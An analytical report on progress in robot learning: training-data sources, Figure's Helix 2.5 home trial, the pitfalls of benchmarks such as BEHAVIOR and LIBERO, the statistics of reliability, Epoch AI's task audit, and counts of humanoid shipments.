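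Teleoperation data gives the best match because the recorded movements are the robot's own. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes teleoperation as slow, costly and tied to hardware, with recordings that tend to cover a narrow set of tasks and places. Every hour of recording occupies a robot and an operator. If each pair produced four usable hours a day for 250 days a year, collecting 100,000 hours in a year would take 100 robots and 100 operators.

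Handheld grippers avoid some of that expense. A person does the task while holding a gripper fitted with a camera, so no robot is needed. Xiaomi collected about 14 times as many hours of recordings this way as with its own robots, but it still needed the robot recordings to teach the model to control a robot's body.

A VLM, Qwen3.5, labelled more than 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks by describing what changed in each clip. The paper describes manual labelling as prohibitive at that scale. Better VLMs can therefore speed up robotics by making data more useful, even if they don't directly improve a robot's movements.

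Simulation is the cheapest way to give robots more practice, since extra attempts need only computing time once engineers have built the simulated world. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review warns that simulators often miss the complexity of real places and are biased towards situations their builders prepared them for. Engineers also need real recordings to check and calibrate simulators, so simulation reduces but does not eliminate the need for real data.

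Training in simulation works best for balance and walking. For Helix 02, the model before Helix 2.5, Figure trained a whole-body controller entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Cloth and other soft objects are much harder to simulate accurately.

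Human video is cheap and varied. Zheng and colleagues used recordings from 9,869 scenes, including shops, repair workshops and homes. But video contains no robot commands and does not show how hard a person is gripping, and software has to estimate the hand's position, often inaccurately. The details of the hand matter because robots trained on wrist movements alone often held tools too weakly or closed their hands too soon.

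A small amount of matched data closes much of that gap. *EgoScale* recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, with the cameras in the same positions. After this extra training, the model scored 0.88 at folding a shirt when given one robot demonstration of the task and 100 human ones. Models trained without the large video collection failed, as did models trained without the matched recordings.

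Figure is investing heavily in human video. It pays people to film their chores for a dataset called Index. In August 2026, Figure's *Introducing Index* reported more than 16 million uploaded videos and 44,000 weekly users. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet* puts payments to contributors at $15 million, or a little under a dollar per video. The company plans to spend $1 billion on data and computing power over the following year, so paying people to film is a small part of the cost.

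Deployed robots produce data while they earn money, including failures that skilled demonstrators rarely make. So far they have produced very little. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Figure's robots at a BMW plant ran for about 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts. By September 2026, Index was receiving about 35 minutes of video every second, or 1,250 hours every 36 minutes. The factory data would also mostly repeat the same job. Larger fleets will produce more hours, but only of work that robots can already do well enough to be deployed for.

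### Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published a test of whether human video can teach a robot household skills. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the trial, describes the rules.

To tidy the room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. To finish the laundry, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket, with a limit of three minutes per towel. To make the bed, it had to place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. A trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished the job or a person had to step in for safety.

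Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes. It kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the recordings it used to teach the tasks. An AI model checked for duplicates, and people reviewed the results. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the evaluation was blind.

Helix 2.5 was pretrained on Index and then fine-tuned for each task. The same tests were also run on a second policy, which had the same design and was trained on the same task recordings, but without pretraining on Index.

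| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall success rate without Index as 9%, but its chart shows 35 successes in 420 trials, or 8.3%. This discrepancy is trivial compared with a difference of 48 percentage points. Trials in the same home are not fully independent, but chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

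The comparison shows that pretraining on human behaviour made these policies much better at familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. It did not test whether the robot could do a chore it had never learned, because Figure had recorded each task elsewhere and fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each.

Index contained some of the same chores. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that no test task made up more than 1.90% of the data. At the September rate, 1.90% of a single day's uploads would still be about 950 hours.

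The trial also gives little evidence on whether Index is a better starting point than a language model, because both policies began with random parameter values. 腾讯科技 notes that Helix 02, by contrast, started from a pretrained VLM. Policies with no pretraining did badly in the VLM4VLA experiments too. A third policy, starting from a VLM and using the same task recordings, would have shown how much of the gain was specific to human behaviour.

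Figure says that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success with half as much task data. The result is more impressive because Helix 02 had learned from recordings made in the place where Figure tested it. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of Index.

If Helix 2.5's approach keeps working, robotics could depend less on language models while still copying their method of large-scale pretraining. That would favour the borrowed-component reading over the one-development reading. The evidence for such a shift is incomplete, because a pretrained VLM helps most with understanding instructions, and a robot with a separate model for each chore barely needs to do that.

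Competitors focused on the 183 failures. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, quotes Tony Zhao of the rival firm Sunday Robotics, who said useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's robot had folded 778 of 785 garments. Each Sunday trial involved one garment, while each Figure trial involved four towels. If each towel is an independent attempt, a 62% success rate for four implies about 89% per towel, still well below Sunday's 99%.

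By the same arithmetic, the effect of Index on the underlying skill looks smaller than Figure's strict scoring suggests. If a robot has 14 toys to collect, raising its success rate with each toy from 81% to 94% raises its chance of clearing the room from about 5% to about 40%. Strict scoring is still right for a customer who wants a tidy room.

Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, went further and argued that the results prove imitation learning cannot generalise. That is too strong, because Ensslen counts a system as generalising only if it works every time in a new place. Helix 2.5 does not meet that standard, but a policy that goes from 8% to 56% in homes it has never entered has carried over something from its training. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, more fairly describes the trial as progress that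 still leaves a substantial gap before dependable household work.

Figure also claims a scaling law for Helix 2.5. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling. Before training the largest model, Figure predicted its error from the three smaller runs and missed by 0.54% of the total change in error. Predicting the result in advance is a better test than fitting a line afterwards, but Figure did this only for prediction error. For task success, it has only two data points, one with Index data and one without.

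### What an outside observer could follow

Generalist AI reported having 270,000 hours of data in November 2025 and said it was adding more than 10,000 a week. By April 2026, when it introduced its next model, GEN-1, it had half a million. The total therefore grew by roughly 10,000 to 11,000 hours a week, which agrees with the stated rate but leaves little room for the acceleration the company also reported. If its scaling exponent were 0.3, the extra data would have lowered the error by about 17%.

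| Series | Values so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI's recordings | 270,000 hours (November 2025), 500,000 (April 2026) | The company's own count, with no measure of variety |
| Figure's Index uploads | 30 minutes of video per second (August 2026), 35 (September) | Counts uploads, not usable recordings |
| Public robot datasets | 92,000 episodes in DROID, about 1 million in Open X-Embodiment | Leaves out private data |
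| Chips used in training | 256 NVIDIA GB200s for *EgoScale*'s human-video stage | Developers report it irregularly |
| Contracts for computing power | $3.5 billion initial commitment by Figure | Measures plans, not training |

Training compute is harder to track than data. An observer would have to collect chip counts and training times from individual papers and convert them to a common unit, and many companies publish neither. Generalist AI says only that its system can process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, enough to go through its 2025 dataset in four and a half days. Contracts appear earlier but are easy to misread. For example, 极客公园 reports that the computing power in Figure's deal with the data-centre company Nscale is not due to start arriving until the second half of 2027.

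Counts of hours and chips measure a company's inputs, not its results. It would be more useful to track the success rate on one fixed test as the dataset grows, keeping the robot and the task recordings the same. Figure could do this by training a model on twice as much Index data and testing it in the same kind of homes as before. If failures followed the rough law in Xiaomi's results, each doubling of the data would cut them by about a fifth, so one doubling would raise Helix 2.5's success rate from 56% to about 64%.

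## Measuring what robots can do

A prediction that Helix 2.5 will reach 64% is useful only if the next test measures the same thing as the last one. A robot's success rate depends on the task, the objects' starting positions, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the amount of human help. Publications often report success rates without most of these details, and a figure's meaning can change when another publication repeats it.

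### How 62 simulated successes became a headline

One competition entry had a 12% success rate on household tasks in a simulator, according to the detailed section of the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The report's summary, however, describes the 12% as a success rate on "real household tasks". *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) uses the report as its source for the claim that humanoid robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks.

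The competition, the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, used 50 tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities based on surveys of what people want robots to do. The simulated robot had two arms on a wheeled base. Teams could train their policies on 200 human demonstrations of each task. The organisers then tested the leading policies on ten hidden versions of each task. A policy had to finish within twice the average time of the human demonstrators, and a run was a full success only if it met every condition in the task's goal.

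The winning team succeeded in 62 of 500 runs (12.4%) and the runner-up in 57, a difference that chance could easily explain. The winners' own account, Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, reports that their policy almost solved some tasks but failed all ten runs of others.

The headline therefore describes one policy that controlled, in a simulator, a robot without legs. Success in real homes could be lower because simulators leave out many physical complications, or higher if someone wants only the easier chores done.

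Stanford HAI contrasts the 12% with a score of 89.4% on RLBench, a test of 18 manipulation tasks, such as stacking items or operating a simple mechanism, with 100 demonstrations for each task. A method called EquAct reached that score by January 2026, up from a best score of about 48% in 2022. Stanford HAI presents the difference between 12% and 89.4% as a gap between unpredictable homes and predictable laboratories, but RLBench is also a simulation.

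A better explanation is that the tasks differ in length and scope. RLBench tasks are short, while the average demonstration in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge lasted more than six and a half minutes, and a robot may have to move between rooms and handle several objects in the right order. A robot that completed each short task 89.4% of the time would complete 19 in a row only about 12% of the time.

### The BEHAVIOR score a year later

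The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled the number of tasks and gave policies less time. The winners' success rate still rose almost fourfold, according to the official results in He, Ye and colleagues (2026), *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, a report by the second-placed team.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Hidden runs per task | 10 | 20 |
| Time limit, relative to human average | 2 times | 1.5 times |
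| Best full-task success | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Best score with partial credit | 0.260 | 0.683 |

The new tasks were not the main reason for the rise. On the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues measured a success rate of 38.1% for their own system, about three times the previous year's winning score, even with the shorter time limit. They tested it on public versions of the tasks, but its public and hidden scores across all 100 tasks were nearly identical, at 40.9% and 41.2%.

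The competition ranks entries by Q-score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines it as the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot completes, so a robot that puts away three of four dishes would score 0.75. The second-placed system's Q-score was 0.615, which implies that its unsuccessful runs met about 35% of their goals on average. Reporting this score as success on 61.5% of tasks would overstate the full-task success rate by half.

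Counting only the best attempts inflates a score even more. When He and colleagues took the best result for each starting arrangement from all their past evaluations, success rose from 40.9% to 79.5%, which they present as an optimistic upper bound. The gap suggests the system can do many tasks it does not do consistently, but a household using it would get the lower rate.

Scores on public test cases can also be misleading. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS succeeded in 454 of 1,000 public runs (45.4%). A competition entry with the same method name scored 32.0% on the hidden test. The two versions may have differed, but the hidden score is the safer guide because teams could not tune their systems to the hidden cases.

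Even the hidden score does not measure how a robot handles an unfamiliar chore, because every task came with demonstrations. The second-placed team adapted its system closely to the test. Its base model, trained on all 100 tasks, succeeded 21.3% of the time. Adding small sets of extra parameters for 17 groups of similar tasks raised this to 26.9%. Further specialisation and changes to how the system tracked and executed tasks raised it to 40.9%.

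General language models also did well. He et al. cite a system that used GPT-6 Astra to attempt all 100 tasks and succeeded in 37%. Its developers ran each task only once, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Each task, including preparation, took an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens.

In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) used Astra for 14 tasks on which their trained policy was weak. Astra's average Q-score on those tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. The comparison favours Astra because the team chose the tasks partly based on Astra's success in earlier trials. Astra had also practised each task in the simulator, where it could save a scene, try again and study human demonstrations.

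The simulation also gave Astra an advantage by pausing while the model was thinking. A typical run took about 38 minutes, roughly 17 times as long as the simulated events. Water on a real stove would keep boiling during those pauses. These results are good evidence that a general language model can work out how to do household tasks, but weak evidence that it can do them at a useful speed.

### When a benchmark stops telling policies apart

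Most good policies nearly solve LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks behind many VLA results, so it has the opposite problem from BEHAVIOR. In the standard test, a policy attempts each of 40 tasks 50 times, for 2,000 runs in total. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for six published models. Five scored between 94.7% and 97.7%, and the older OpenVLA scored 76.2%.

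Newer models report averages above 98%. At that level, the margin of error from chance is about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, so a half-point lead may be due to chance. Small differences in the test software can have a larger effect. Choi and colleagues found that OpenVLA scored about 3 points lower without a particular image crop that its paper did not mention. Another model, X-VLA, fell from 97.8% to 42% when the software gave it data on the robot's position from the wrong source.

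A nearly perfect score can also hide dependence on familiar conditions. Researchers therefore built altered versions of LIBERO. LIBERO-PRO is meant to distinguish skill from memorisation, and LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as the camera position and the wording of instructions. In the VLAct experiments, moving the camera lowered the ordinary Qwen3-VL policy's success rate on LIBERO-Plus to below 50%. Rewording the instructions lowered it far less, but rewording would also not affect a policy that ignores its instructions.

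RoboTwin, a simulated test of 50 two-armed tasks, shows how much a ranking can depend on test conditions. According to *XPolicyLab* (2026), in August 2026 the top policy in the standard scenes succeeded 77.8% of the time there, but 1.9% of the time in randomised scenes. π0.5 was third in the standard scenes, at 70.7%, but had the best randomised score of the top ten, at 46.0%.

Harder benchmarks still leave room for improvement. In *XPolicyLab*'s August table, the best success rate on RoboDojo's simulated tasks was 14.9%. People can therefore cite a recent benchmark to claim either that robots have "solved" manipulation or that they almost always fail.

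### Testing on real robots

Tests on real robots avoid the simplifications of a simulator, but each run takes time, wears the equipment and requires someone to put the objects back. Researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026). If a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 96%.

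To learn more from each trial, Liao and colleagues used a statistical model to select the combination of object position, table height and camera view that would be most informative about the policy's performance. From 2,331 real trials across three tasks, they estimate that this method usually needs 20 to 40 fewer trials per 100 than choosing combinations at random. They also note that policies tend to be more sensitive to the camera view and starting positions than to lighting or background.

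RoboArena spreads robot evaluation across institutions. Volunteers run pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which is which, and record which one did better. A rating system like the one used in chess combines these comparisons into a ranking. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that this method suits robotics because it needs relatively few expensive runs, and because tasks from many people are harder to tune for than a fixed list.

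Such a rating is only relative. In the chess system, a 100-point lead means that a policy should win about 64% of its comparisons. The winner may have finished the job or only failed less badly, so one cannot tell from a rising rating whether robots have become reliable enough to use.

Shared testing also relies on the volunteers to finish their evaluations. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left their assigned RoboArena evaluations unfinished, and discusses this as a form of benchmark hacking. If a team is more likely to abandon comparisons with certain results, the remaining comparisons will produce a biased ranking.

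A simulator can replace some real trials if researchers have checked its predictions against a real robot. The robot developer X Square Robot checked a benchmark this way in *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). For a model trained only on real data, scores in the simulator and on the robot had a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), so the simulated scores accounted for about 70% of the variation in the real ones. That makes the simulator useful for comparing results, but not accurate enough to certify that a robot is safe or reliable.

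### Four conditions for a claim of progress

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers from 2023 to May 2026, proposes four conditions that a benchmark score must meet to support a claim of progress:

1. The benchmark distinguishes among the best models.
2. The metrics measure the ability that the researchers claim.
3. The procedure is standard enough for readers to compare papers.
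4. Researchers have evidence that the score predicts performance in the setting they care about.

The survey concludes that current practice fails all four. Three benchmarks, including LIBERO, account for more than 70% of the papers that test in simulation. Almost all papers report a success rate, and 57.9% use it as their only main metric, although it does not measure speed, jerky movement or unsafe contact. Only 16.7% report confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty. Real-robot tests differ so much in their robots, objects and rules that their results are hard to compare.

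The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook. For example, SimplerEnv closely predicted the performance of earlier policies on the two robot set-ups its developers copied, but the survey cites later work in which SimplerEnv failed to predict the performance of newer general-purpose VLAs. Evidence that a simulator is realistic therefore applies only to the robots, tasks and kinds of policy that researchers have checked.

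The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge meets some of these conditions. The top six entries scored between 28.9% and 48.2% under the same rules, so the test separates them clearly. Partial credit adds information about unfinished tasks. The rise from 12.4% to 48.2% is strong evidence of progress at BEHAVIOR tasks, but only indirect evidence about household robots, because the competition does not show how well success in its simulated homes predicts success in real ones.

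### How many trials does reliability take?

A simple formula describes how failures compound over a long task. If a robot completes each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is:

P(whole task) = pⁿ

A robot that completes each step of a ten-step task 95% of the time would finish the whole task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To finish the whole task 95% of the time, it would need to complete each step about 99.5% of the time.

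The formula assumes that the robot cannot recover. Suppose it detects every failed step and gets one more attempt, also with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the ten-step task about 97.5% of the time. So recovery can help more than a modest improvement in the original movement. It won't help if the first failure broke the glass, and a robot that misjudged an object once may well do so again.

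Proving that a robot is reliable takes many more trials than showing that it can do the task. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below f with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n is about 3 ÷ f

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
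| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that succeeds in every trial of a typical real-robot experiment could therefore still fail one attempt in six. To support a claim that a robot fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. At five minutes per trial, including resetting the scene, 3,000 trials would take 250 hours.

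The trials must also resemble the robot's future work. Three thousand successes with identical towels in one laundry are weak evidence that a robot can handle shirts in someone's bedroom. This is a practical reason to follow robots in regular use, because they can make thousands of attempts at a job that a customer needs done.

Large samples also help to distinguish between good systems. In the 2026 RoboEval Challenge, the three leading policies scored within 0.002 of one another on 50 runs per task. The organisers then ran each policy 1,000 times per task on new cases. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports final scores of 0.988, 0.982 and 0.978, with statistically significant differences between every pair.

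### Epoch AI's audit of 14 tasks

A benchmark score does not show whether anyone can use the robot. To address this question, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined demonstrations and commercial deployments for 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain placed each task in one of five stages.

| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
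|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
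| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in the real world, within a limited area or scope | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially, with proven value and adequate safety and quality | Picking and placing varied items; manoeuvring underwater |

The audit considers four criteria: reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new objects and places. It describes transfer as the main obstacle, because most demonstrations involve a robot trained for one task in one setting. Speed matters less because robots can work longer hours than people. They are typically 3 to 10 times slower, but a robot that works 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours of human work at a third of human speed, though only two hours at a tenth.

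**Picking and placing varied items** reached production because warehouses can arrange the work around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it cannot manage one. It can do this job even though it can barely move from its position and works in an area without people. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses exceeds 99% and may reach 99.9%.

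Strong evidence showed that robots could reliably fold simple laundry items. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. The company's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Physical Intelligence's robot folded unfamiliar items in a new home. The audit nevertheless kept laundry folding at "validated in lab" because nobody had commercially deployed a robot that could fold the full range of basic clothes.

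**Connecting cables inside a PC** shows why a good demonstration may not prove that robots can do a whole task. The Chinese battery maker CATL reported 99% reliability for humanoids that insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. Other robots had inserted plugs into accessible ports, but no robot had attempted the whole PC task, which requires working in a cramped case with little visibility. The audit therefore classified the task as having significant limits even in the laboratory.

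Cooking was further behind, although robots had grilled meat and made omelettes and sandwiches. The audit's definition requires a robot to prepare a sandwich, pasta and a salad, and then to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. No robot had attempted to learn recipes this way. Rivière and Denain acknowledge that robots had been shown cooking more often than assembling furniture, and that the two tasks were in the same stage partly because the audit defined cooking more strictly.

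A looser definition could raise a rating without any change in the robots, which is a weakness of the audit as a measuring instrument. The stages also combine ability with adoption, so a task could stay below the production stage because customers don't want the robot. But the definitions are public, and anyone who keeps them fixed can repeat the audit. The audit also checks for human help that a video may hide, and notes, for instance, that 1X's household robot did not appear to be watering plants autonomously.

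### What late 2026 changes

The new evidence strengthens some ratings but does not clearly move any household task to a higher stage. Laundry and bedroom tidying have advanced the most. Figure's trial of Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes is much better evidence of transfer than a demonstration in a company's own apartment. But Figure rented the homes for the test, and the robot fell well short of the 90% reliability that Rivière and Denain think could open a large consumer market. Both tasks still fit the "validated in lab" stage.

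The charger test in *ScaleVLA* is encouraging for inserting small objects, but it does not show that a robot can handle unfamiliar keys, cards and straws, so the rating of "significant limits in lab" still fits.

Robotic furniture assembly still appears to be at an early research stage. Larchenko and colleagues tested their policy on two simulated attachment tasks, mounting a camera on a tripod and making cabinet doors. The policy scored zero in all eight cases, even when Astra could take over for short periods. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on embodied tasks, found a similar weakness. Its three strongest agents together succeeded in 38% of attempts to transport objects but only 11% of attempts to use tools.

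Cooking has progressed in simulation. After practising a brisket task, Astra scored 0.33 and 1.0 on two arrangements it had not practised, compared with 0.07 for the trained policy on that task. This does not meet the audit's definition of cooking, which requires real meals and learning new recipes from a few demonstrations. The assessment of kitchen cleaning is also unchanged, and the language models that Artificial Analysis tested on a simulated humanoid could barely load a dishwasher.

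### Why the audit says little about convergence

The audit rates the best robot for each task, whatever its design, so it measures robots' abilities well but is a poor guide to whether language AI is responsible for them. A better camera, a cheaper gripper or a redesigned warehouse could also raise a rating. An underwater vehicle can inspect a pipe without a language model, and Rivière and Denain note that purpose-built systems already work well for the tasks in commercial use.

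The opposite error occurs if a task's rating stays the same even though robotics has become more dependent on language AI. This could happen if a language model made robots much better at understanding requests but they remained too clumsy to use outside the laboratory.

A robot policy can be labelled a "VLA" (vision-language-action model) even if it takes no language as input. Larchenko and colleagues built their policy on π0.5 but replaced the written instruction for each task with a learned numerical code, and cut the model's vocabulary from 257,152 entries to 256. The policy still benefited from the pretraining of its underlying vision-language model, but because it was given no text, its success rate cannot show that a better understanding of language makes a better robot.

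The BEHAVIOR results are more informative because the leaderboard records each entry's method. The two best systems of 2025 were VLAs, while second and third place in 2026 went to world action models. He and colleagues report a substantial improvement after switching from π0.5 to a world action model. Their new system uses NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, which also contains a language component, so the robot still uses language AI. But the improvement suggests that progress in video models may account for part of the rise.

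A more direct test of convergence is to change the language model and keep as much else as possible the same, as *ScaleVLA* does. Anthropic has tested language models as supervisors that accept or reject the movements a VLA proposes. Earlier models made the VLA much less useful, while the best current ones make it perform only slightly worse than it does alone. But on tasks that the VLA cannot do by itself, the strongest models already provide a net benefit.

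An annual version of this test could help show whether newer language models are improving what robots can do, which Epoch's audit does not. For each task, researchers would run the best available robot with its usual controller, with last year's language model and with this year's. They would have to keep the supporting software the same, since *Embodied First Exam* found that changing it can shift a model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points. If success rose just as much with the usual controller, the improvement would have come from something other than the language model.

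## Counting robots, money and factory capacity

A new language model can raise a robot's test scores within days, but building robots, selling them and putting them to work takes much longer. Analysts track these steps by counting shipments, deployments, investment and factory output. Most of these counts have risen quickly, but they could rise whether or not language AI and robotics were converging. They are useful evidence of convergence only if we also know what the robots do and whose models control them.

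### How many humanoids?

The most widely quoted count comes from the market research firm Counterpoint Research. The firm found that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site, put the third-quarter increase at 45% in *The global humanoid robot index*. That cannot be growth over a year earlier, because makers would have had to ship 11,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2025 alone, more than the estimated 10,500 for the whole second half of that year. The estimate combines two Counterpoint Research reports. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the total for the year, and Counterpoint Research (2026) reported more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026,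 up nearly 300%, which implies about 5,500 in the first half of 2025.

The 45% does match growth over average quarterly shipments in the first half of 2026, which were about 11,000. If shipments were already rising then, growth from the second quarter to the third was less than 45%. Third-quarter shipments were probably up about 200% from a year earlier, assuming half of the shipments in late 2025 came in the third quarter.

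UBTech accounts for more than half of the latest increase in world humanoid shipments. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) gives Counterpoint's market shares for the third quarter, which imply that UBTech shipped about 3,200 humanoids, up from an average of about 480 in the first two quarters. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped slightly fewer in the third quarter than in an average quarter earlier in the year.

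Other organisations' totals for the first half of 2026 differ widely. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives the count by IDC, another market research firm. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three other counts. TechNode (2026) reports the same total as Smart Analytics Global, with more detail.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Growth over a year earlier | AgiBot's shipments |
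|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | About 275% | 8,400 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Nearly 300% | 9,700 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 432% | Over 8,600 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only | Not given | Not given |

Every count that gives a growth rate shows that shipments roughly quadrupled or more. The totals may differ partly because of definitions. Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, whose products include a two-armed robot on wheels, and an analyst who counted only robots with legs would get a lower total. Many of the figures come from the manufacturers, and VerWey warns that nobody can independently verify such numbers.

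Company accounts provide a partial check on shipment estimates. Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, reports that the research firm Omdia estimated shipments of about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, with AgiBot first at 5,168 and Unitree second. Unitree's prospectus, published when it listed its shares in Shanghai, says it sold 5,215 humanoids that year. If that figure and Omdia's figure for AgiBot are both right, Unitree should have ranked first.

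Unitree's accounts also show why units are a poor measure of the size of the business. The prospectus gives an average price of about 166,400 yuan in 2025. At that price, the 7,000 humanoids that Counterpoint attributes to Unitree in the first half of 2026 would have brought in about 1.16 billion yuan. But *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, puts Unitree's revenue at 1.817 billion yuan for the first nine months, including 665 million in the third quarter. That leaves 1.15 billion for the first half from all products, including robot dogs. Either Unitree's average price fell a lot or the shipment count is too high. A lower price is more likely, since its cheapest humanoid now costs $4,900.

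### What buyers use them for

Entertainment and performance, together with data production and research, accounted for more than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026. Service and guidance, for example in shops, accounted for another 19%, manufacturing for 13%, and warehousing and logistics for 5%. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and other public venues.

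TechNode's report seems to contradict this, because it puts more than 70% of shipments under "industrial and commercial" applications. The difference may only reflect how the categories are defined, since renting a humanoid to dance at a shopping centre is a commercial use but not an industrial one. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

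How robots are used is more relevant to convergence than the total number. A robot can perform the same dance every evening without a language model, and a robot that greets visitors may use one to talk but not to move. Data-production robots are more relevant because developers buy them to record training data for robot models. These purchases are part of the feedback loop between hardware and models, but they also mean that some demand comes from the AI industry itself rather than from customers who need work done. A separate count of these robots would be more useful than the combined total in Counterpoint's release.

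### Humanoids beside other robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates production of five kinds of robot. The last column converts the paper's doubling times into annual growth.

| Kind of robot | Produced in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | About 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
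| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months | 29% |

Factories still automate mainly with robotic arms, although humanoids get much of the publicity. Counterpoint's figures imply that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories, warehouses and logistics companies in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 rate, manufacturers would have made about 285,000 robotic arms in the same period, roughly 70 for each of those humanoids.

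The slow growth in robot arms is only weak evidence that language models have not yet changed factory automation much, because a factory can put a new model on an arm it already owns. Robotics could come to depend heavily on language AI without any change in the number of arms produced. To detect this, analysts would need to count how many robots run a pretrained model.

### Robots that earn their keep

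HumanoidMegaHub reported in December 2026 that Amazon had built a robot model with 62 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest RT-2, and was running it on 500 robots. Amazon says it has a million robots, so the model controls about one in every 2,000. The number of robots running the model is a better indicator of convergence than the size of the fleet. If that number rose to 50,000, a large pretrained model would be directing a substantial part of the company's physical work, even if the fleet did not grow.

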